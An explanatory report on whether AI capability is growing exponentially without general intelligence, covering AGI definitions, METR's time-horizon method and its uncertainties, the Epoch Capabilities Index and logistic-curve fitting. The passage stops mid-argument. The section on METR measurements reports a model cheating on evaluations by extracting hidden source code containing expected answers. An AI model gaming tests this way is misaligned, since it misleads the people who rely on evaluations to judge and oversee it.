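# Exponential AI progress without general intelligence, and its effects on science and the economy

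## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since late 2022, when large language models came into wide use. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code. In many accounts of where this leads, the world changes after researchers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to match skilled humans across essentially all cognitive tasks. Another view is that AI capability, meaning what an AI system can do when someone tries it on tasks, is growing exponentially, that this growth does not depend on reaching AGI, and that it will transform research and work before AGI arrives.

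The question involves three claims: that AI capability is growing exponentially, that this growth can continue without general intelligence, and that it would bring large economic change. Evidence for one claim should not be taken as evidence for the next, though it often is. Even if capability is growing exponentially, the growth might need general intelligence to continue. Models could double the length of the tasks they manage every few months, then stall at work that takes a person half a year and that nobody does well without learning on the job. If the growth does continue without anything like general intelligence, large economic change still might not follow, because hospitals and law firms keep their old routines or because the tasks that AI cannot do hold up the ones it can.

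In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) thought it plausible that wider use of the AI then available, in surveillance or autonomous weapons, could permanently change policing or war even without further technical advances.

### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is then constant. If the doubling time is d months, the quantity grows each year by a factor of

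2^(12/d)

A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year (2^(12/7)), and one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 8 (2^3). Over three years, the factors are about 35 and 512, so people who disagree by a few months about the doubling time are predicting very different futures.

Exponential growth can be slow. An economy that grows 2% a year is growing exponentially, but it takes 35 years to double. Some measures of AI cannot keep growing exponentially because they have a maximum, such as a test score, which stops at 100%. Exponential AI progress therefore has to be measured with a quantity that has no built-in maximum, such as the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

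The main alternative to the exponential is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. It starts out almost exponential, then flattens as the quantity nears a ceiling. The number of people who own a new product tends to grow this way, since few first-time buyers are left once nearly everyone has one. The two curves look much the same early on, so a run of steady doublings is weak evidence about how long the doublings will last.

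### What "general" means

The "general" in AGI originally distinguished it from "narrow" AI. In a 2026 essay, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner recalls that when people started to talk about AGI in the early 2000s, existing AI programs did narrow tasks, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam. Anything much broader was so far off that nobody had to say exactly what would count as AGI.

Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI has defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), use the cognitive range of a well-educated adult as the standard instead of economic value. François Chollet focuses on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), sort such definitions by whether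 the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include everything, everything humans can do, or only the important part.

AI has advanced unevenly, so a system can meet one definition and fall well short of another. Toner argues that the differences between definitions might not have mattered if AI had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimp to a human, because a system would have met all of them at about the same time.

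In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, declared that it had arrived. The AGI Society, a research association, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test. The field has no generally accepted test. Months earlier, the writer Robin Sloan had announced that AGI was here because language models turned out to do far more than people trained them to do (quoted in Willison, 2026).

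If Sloan's kind of breadth is enough to count as AGI, then AGI already exists and it makes no sense to ask what AI will do without it. The question needs a more demanding definition, such as matching skilled humans across essentially all cognitive tasks.

### Specialised systems, or one uneven model

AI could advance short of that standard in two ways. One is for developers to build more and more specialised systems, each for one kind of problem, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, want the field to go this way. They argue that humans are not general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player ever, yet he loses to programs that are not especially hard to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards. People are still very useful, and an AI system could be too without being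 general. The researchers also argue that a system that uses limited energy and computation on a few tasks will tend to beat one that spreads them over many.

The point about usefulness is hard to dispute. The point about limited resources is weaker because it assumes that each task needs its own share of resources, but a system that learns one task may learn part of another in the process.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes a "society" of domain-specific systems that resolve conflicts with one another and pass information across fields. Such a society might have many of the useful properties people expect of AGI without containing an all-knowing model.

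The alternative to a collection of specialists is a single model that attempts almost any cognitive task but is far better at some than at others. Researchers call such a model "jagged". Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a jaggedness index in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. They then cap extreme values, and the index is the standard deviation of the results across tasks. It is zero for a model that beats people by the same margin on every task, or trails them by the same margin on every task.

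Morris and colleagues illustrate their method with only two tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above average on the first task and 0.47 above on the second, and the index fell to 0.91. Two tasks cannot establish a trend, but the example shows how a model can become more even and more capable at the same time.

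The leading models of late 2026 are broad but uneven in this way. The same model writes software, drafts legal documents and works on mathematics, which no specialised system does. The unevenness shows up in ordinary use. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a range of jobs before its launch and described the results in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. The model wrote a business plan that would have impressed him from a team of his MBA students. It also wrote an empirical paper on the effects of changing government fees for registering a company, which on a first read he thought was better than what he expects from second-year doctoral students.

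But the paper ran to 182 pages because every criticism led to a new analysis and nothing was ever cut. Mollick had asked the model to preregister the study by publicly recording the hypotheses and methods in advance, but it had not. A teaching website about a famously hard literature course was accurate but joyless until he complained.

Mollick's verdict is "Jagged AGI", by which he means almost AGI. His bar for AGI is low. A model must be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. That leaves out physical work, dealings with other people and, by his own account, most actual jobs. These are one user's trials, and nobody has fully checked the paper's results. Still, they fit the description of a model that will attempt nearly anything but has gaps that are hard to predict from its strengths.

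The line between specialised and broad AI systems is sometimes unclear. A broad model can use specialised systems as tools. For example, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* that a broad model with internet access can download a chess engine when asked to play chess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts some models that predict the structure of molecules as general-purpose, because they cover diverse classes of molecules and people can adapt them to various tasks.

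The distinction still affects how growth would spread. Specialised systems improve field by field, and each field needs its own data and builders. An improvement in a broad model could reach many fields at once, if it carries over to tasks outside the model's training.

### Transformative AI

"AGI" describes a system, so the effects of AI need a separate term. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then worked on AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI whose effects on society are comparable to or greater than those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whatever its inner design. A collection of specialised programs could qualify, but a machine with every human ability would not if nobody used it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction and reserves AGI for human-level capability.

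Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found this comparison with past revolutions too vague and divided transformative AI into levels. Every level involves practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
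| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society, usually with a pervasive rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The measures of human progress and well-being themselves, or trends that had seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI corresponds to their radical level, while their "transformative" level describes a considerably smaller change. Two people who both predict transformative AI may therefore be predicting changes of very different size.

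The narrow level plainly does not need AGI. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* gives examples such as a model with strong biological knowledge in the hands of someone who wants to build a weapon. It is much harder to settle whether the radical level needs AGI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think it could come from a single human-level system or from many separate services that together perform most economically relevant tasks. They call this plausible but give no probability. They concede that no single technology has clearly had such an effect in the past. However, they argue that AI is better understood as a method that produces a cluster of technologies, and clusters seem to have brought about the earlier revolutions.

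### Before AGI or after it

In *The first type of transformative AI?* (December 2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers the order in which AI's major effects might arrive. On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI systems carry out increasingly ambitious tasks, growth picks up across many sectors, and social structures shift at unprecedented speed. Research also speeds up, though it still needs humans. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an ever faster rate, begins in earnest only later. On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough starts the explosion, so AGI arrives in a world much like the present one. On the "epistemics first" path, AI changes how people find information and make decisions before the most capable autonomous systems appear.

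Forethought is not convinced by the case for concentrating on the silent path. Today's systems already seem close to the kind that could power important changes. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems somewhat short of AGI should be able to do a great deal. Uptake can also be sudden once a product is good enough. The notes to the newsletter version, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, cite smartphones and navigation apps as products that went from niche to widespread in under a decade. These arguments are based on how technologies usually behave, and they leave open how large the early effects would be. Forethought is more confident that the order matters than it is in any particular order.

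The most direct opposition comes from people who expect very fast progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, think AI could remake the world within a decade, but they expect the radical changes to come once general intelligence exists. They explained this in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay written with Narayanan and Kapoor and published in Asterisk in November 2025. The essay uses "strong AGI" for systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do faster and more cheaply.

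Both camps agree that until then, AI is broadly a normal technology. When it takes over a task, the people who did it can probably move to another. When it automates part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up, but not dramatically. The *AI 2027* group expects the sharp acceleration to come when AI fully automates AI research. Their median dates for strong AGI at the time were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. They allow that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, especially if the step from most jobs to nearly all jobs takes a long time.

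Both camps also expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count the internet, like electricity, as a general-purpose technology, so an effect of that size would already reach their middle level. The camps mostly disagree about the radical level, and about whether any change at that level can come before AGI.

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AGI marks a dividing line. They argue that the nuclear weapon was a milestone because its explosion clearly showed that it worked and its effects on world politics were immediate, and that AGI has neither property. A definition of AGI based on economic impact describes the state of the world as much as the system, and nobody can check it in a laboratory. A definition based on human-like internals requires observing them, which nobody knows how to do reliably. A definition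 based on behaviour relies in practice on benchmarks, which developers can beat without making anything useful. They expect the economic effects to unfold over decades, as organisations adapt, and to begin long before AI is human-like in every respect.

They accept that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal, and that their framework would then have failed. They doubt this will happen, because they think developers cannot build strong AGI in the laboratory alone and will need a long feedback loop with the real world. If they are right, much of the economic change has to come before AGI, since developers would need weaker systems to be widely used in order to build it.

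## How AI capability is measured

Much of the case for exponential growth in AI capability is based on one graph, first published in March 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, normally measure the percentage of tasks a model solves. That percentage gives little idea of how useful the model would be. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who made the graph at METR, proposed a measure called the time horizon, which converts the score into human working time.

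### From task attempts to a time horizon

To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to finish it as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so a single slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

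Time Horizon 1.1, the suite behind most of the published figures, has about 230 tasks. METR counts 66 very short software actions, 157 longer software tasks and five machine-learning research problems. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check.

A model then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, inside software that lets it run code and use other tools. Each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which runs downhill in this case, from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

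P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are the values that best fit the model's record. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family.

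Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, imply roughly h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. Raising that to the power 1/0.6 gives about 0.099, and multiplying by 12 hours gives about 71 minutes. So a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 71 minutes or less. If β were 1.2, the 80% horizon would be almost four hours.

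The same formula puts this model's 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, but that estimate is unreliable. According to a note for METR by one of the paper's main authors, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones. METR publishes only the 50% and 80% horizons, which are not independent because both are calculated from the same two fitted numbers.

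The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be how long a model can work on its own. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The comparison is with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, because the tasks require no knowledge of a particular firm or its code.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model can do will therefore get more from it than the 50% figure suggests.

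### The series so far

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The values for the first three models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* announcement of January 2026.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 53 minutes (corrected) |
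| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes (corrected) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week (new task suite) |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every four and a half months.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. The code had penalised steep slopes, which made every fitted curve too shallow. For strong models, this pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks. The fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 5 hours 20 minutes to 4 hours 53 minutes.

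By the time METR tested Mythos Preview, its tasks were nearly too easy to measure the models' abilities. When METR added the model to its graph in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on which runs METR counted as cheating and how it scored them.

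In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which reports measurements from a new suite that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

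Calculating a growth rate from that value and the earlier ones would be unwise, because part of any jump between suites may come from the change in tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1, an increase of more than half for the same model.

### How precise the horizons are

METR's error bars are wide. When it first measured Opus 4.5, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a METR note, the author admitted having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. A measured gain of 10% or 20% over the previous model therefore means very little, though such gains make headlines.

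The largest source of error is the choice of tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, only about 230 tasks cover durations from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. A few long tasks can therefore greatly change a leading model's measured horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%.

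Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the research problems. Nearly all of the effect came from four of these problems, which focus on optimisation, or getting the best possible result by some measure. Opus 4.5 had succeeded on them between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at this kind of work. METR regards the scores as legitimate and thinks the episode shows how much a few tasks can affect the results.

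The shape of the curve adds another error. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures steepens the curve, which lowers the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves give recent models 50% horizons up to 35% lower and 80% horizons up to twice as high.

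Human completion times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of some of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower the leading 50% horizons by around 30%, but METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Applying one such correction and removing public tasks gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure.

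These errors affect the estimated length of a horizon more than its growth. The gap between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes is a little over one doubling, or about five months of progress at the recent pace, which is too small to explain a 200-fold rise. An error that grows with task length would be worse because it would change the slope of the whole trend. Most of the longer tasks lack timed human attempts, and METR acknowledges in its note that consistent mistakes in estimating how long they take people could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025.

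### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon is measured on one collection of mostly software tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI, instead combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Simply averaging the scores would not work, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models, new ones are too hard for old models, and most models have scores for only a minority of them.

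Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay he wrote as a contractor for Forethought, sets out the equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. σ is the same logistic function that METR uses. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the models are three units apart. With about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, a computer can search for the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can then receive comparable ratings without having taken the same tests, provided other models link the tests they did take.

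Epoch's capability index has an arbitrary zero and unit size, as IQ does. Epoch's rating of GPT-5 went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch changed the scale. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch estimates the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

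Plotted against time, the ECI looks like a nearly straight line, while the time horizon curves upwards ever more steeply. The two graphs are consistent because the ECI corresponds to the *logarithm* of the time horizon. METR's equation has log h where Epoch's has C, and log t where Epoch's has D. When a logarithm rises by equal steps, the quantity itself multiplies by equal factors, so steady gains in the ECI correspond to repeated doublings of the time horizon. At an ECI gain of 14 points a year and a time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, each doubling corresponds to about four ECI points.

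METR's raw scores follow the same pattern. Lewis found that a model's time horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of the suite it solves. The spread of task lengths would produce about the same result. The tasks range from one second to 20 hours, which is 16 doublings, so each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks if they were evenly spread. A steady rise in the share of tasks solved therefore becomes exponential when METR expresses it in hours.

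### Is there a scale of capability?

On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences. For example, going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as much warming as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Exponential growth is a claim about multiples, so measuring it requires a scale that also has a true zero, such as Kelvin.

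Lewis argues that no current measure of AI is an interval scale of capability, meaning a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in capability. If he is right, "exponential" and "linear" describe growth on the chosen measure, and no one can yet say which describes growth in capability itself.

If one pupil gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but the scores don't show that she is 50% better. A loose connection between score and ability is enough to rank people, but comparing the sizes of the gaps between them requires a connection close to a law of nature. Sprint times come near that standard for speed. There is no such measure for footballers, although everyone agrees that some are far better than others.

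The logistic function in the ECI determines which capability gaps count as equal. On a benchmark with α = 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% each represent one unit of capability. Epoch's researchers also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which makes the first rise represent more than three times as much capability as the second. The two versions fitted the benchmark data about equally well, with R² values (the share of variation the model explains) of 0.864 and 0.868, so the data cannot show which gaps are equal.

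Lewis considers this a minor problem for the broad shape of the graph, and he worries more about the benchmarks. Researchers design them to distinguish between current models, so the measure changes as the models do. Benchmarks released in 2024 or later distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that newer models are trained to do well. The ECI and the time horizon both began to rise faster in 2024. This seems to confirm that progress accelerated, but both measures may be distorted in the same way, because METR's suite has a similar break between very short tasks and longer ones. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration would also explain it.

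The objection applies to some closely watched claims about AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's own index, which is the same kind of index as the ECI. "Twice as fast" compares the index's slope in two periods, so it assumes that a point near the top represents as much improvement as a point lower down. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully verify the conclusion.

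Time horizons are harder to criticize in this way because hours have a true zero and two hours is twice as long as one. Lewis instead suggests that the exponential arises because the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty relative to their ability. A mathematics doctoral student might need an hour for an exam question that would take an amateur weeks with the textbooks, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times more capable. Studies of how long people take over test questions find a similar pattern, in which differences in ability multiply the time rather than add to it. If Lewis is right, a model that improved by equal steps would show an exponentially growing time horizon because of how human completion times grow with difficulty.

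Lewis also considers what would follow if capability were proportional to the time horizon. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, and the increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. Opus 4.6, a routine update released about three months later, would therefore be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone who uses both models would accept this. Adding a constant or changing the unit does not help, because neither changes which gap is larger. The time horizon therefore cannot be an interval scale of capability as the word is ordinarily used.

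### What a doubling is worth

Lewis's argument weakens claims about hours much less. A firm that pays its programmers by the hour might give a model only the programming jobs it gets right four times in five. If the model's 80% horizon goes from one hour to two, the firm can hand over jobs twice as long. Redrawing the axis changes neither this nor the date at which a fitted trend reaches a given length. The METR team's original trend reaches 167 working hours, about a month, in 2030 on any axis. Lewis grants that being able to do tasks twice as long is "not a crazy bid" for being twice as productive.

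The value of doubling a model's time horizon depends on how long the horizon already is. An increase from one second to two is worth almost nothing to an employer, but an increase from four hours to eight could be worth a lot if many of the firm's tasks take that long and the firm can tell good results from bad. According to the METR note, doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that gets automated. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

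OpenAI's records of its own research work allow a rough check on METR's results, which come from tidier tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) completed 23% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13% of those that would take four to eight. By the autumn, they completed 46% and 35%. They did better on the four-to-eight-hour tasks in the autumn than on the two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate had more than doubled within the year. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

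OpenAI's agents still failed more often than not on tasks of two to four hours, even though GPT-6 Astra scored about a working week on METR's benchmark at the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds in the company's data that the length of task AI could handle there at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Four months of records from one company are limited evidence against a trend of several years, but they come from the kind of work the trend is supposed to predict.

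A high ECI does not guarantee that a model can do useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Popular accounts often treat a doubling of task length as a doubling of AI capability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) fitted a doubling time of about seven months to METR's 80% horizons for 2019 to 2025 and extended the curve to 2030. They wrote that AI would then be roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

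The factor of 5000 is calculated correctly, but it describes growth in the length of tasks a model can complete. It equals a little over 12 doublings, which at seven months each would take about seven years from GPT-4's release. GPT-4's 50% horizon is 3.5 minutes, and multiplying that by 5000 gives about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. A model that could finish a seven-week software project half the time would be a remarkable product and would matter to employers. Calling it 5000 times more capable gives a false impression of precision and adds no information.

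How much more capable one model is than another depends heavily on the scale used, as figures from O'Neill and colleagues show. If AI in 2030 is 5000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5, then GPT-5 must be 25 times as capable as GPT-4. They also report scores on the test of general intelligence by Hendrycks and colleagues, where GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, which makes GPT-5 about twice as capable on that scale. O'Neill and colleagues caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but even if it did, the factor of 25 would be no better founded.

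## Whether the measured growth is exponential

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and perhaps faster since 2024. If the growth were logistic, the doubling time would lengthen as the horizon neared its ceiling.

### Why early data do not show a ceiling

The table compares an exponential curve with two logistic curves that start at the same value and growth rate. The logistic curves have ceilings of 1000 and 100.

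| Periods | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1024 | 506 | 91 |

After five periods, the exponential is at 32 and the lowest curve is at 24. According to METR (2026), the error bars on its time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so nobody could use such measurements to tell these curves apart at that point. After ten periods, the exponential is 11 times as high as the lowest curve.

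Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this happens ("sigmoid" is the general name for an S-shaped curve). A logistic curve grows at the rate

k(1 − y/L)

where y is the current value, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. While y is small, the expression in brackets is almost 1 and the growth is almost exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, so a doubling time of four months has become about 4.4 months.

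If the ceiling were ten working weeks, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about one working week would be a tenth of it. At the recent pace, the horizon would reach five working weeks in about 13 months, then gain fewer hours each month. Today's measurements would show little sign of this slowdown.

Early data therefore show a lot about k but very little about L, and for some S-curves nothing about L. Sandberg and colleagues construct one that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, so even unlimited perfect measurements below that point would not show where the ceiling is. They also simulate two epidemics whose case counts are the same for about 18 days, then diverge strongly because the populations differ in immunity and incubation time. Similarly, horizons measured on tasks that take minutes or hours may reveal little about a limit that only affects tasks that take several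 months, such as the need to learn on the job.

Fitting a logistic curve to early data usually produces an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate tends to be too low. The fit places the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten, close to the present, and the ceiling at about twice the current value. Forecasters have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production while production kept rising. A July 2020 paper used a logistic model to predict about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, and the true number was already at least ten times that when Sandberg and colleagues wrote. They suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows sharply early on.

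Even data covering most of a logistic curve can give a poor estimate of its ceiling. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook simulated 16 points from a curve with a ceiling of 1 and added a little noise. When all the points came from before the inflection, his software could not find a best fit. When the points extended to 88% of the ceiling, the fitted ceilings still ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 over repeated trials.

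METR gives much the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its horizons. It has seen no slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the curve's ceiling.

### A fit that put the slowdown in the past

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's data for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). Their curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, whereas METR's paper had put it far in the future. They concluded that AI might soon plateau, though they also called continued exponential growth plausible. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

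The result depends heavily on how error is measured. The chosen curve has the smallest squared error in the horizon itself, while METR's trend minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon. If a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 7 minutes instead of 3.5, the squared error is about 12. If the curve is 10% too low for GPT-5, whose horizon was 137 minutes on METR's original suite, it misses by about 14 minutes and the squared error is about 188. A 10% error on GPT-5 therefore counts about 15 times as much as a 100% error on GPT-4.

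The few newest models largely determine Ge and colleagues' logistic fit, and the exponential rise over the previous years hardly affects it. METR's error bars are multiplicative, about a factor of two at any horizon length, which is a good reason to fit the logarithm of the horizon. The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair, because they chose their curve to minimise this error and METR did not.

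Later models provide a better test. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection. Forum user tdko lists the horizons of the best models around June 2025 as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. Doubling these horizons puts the fitted ceiling between three and four hours.

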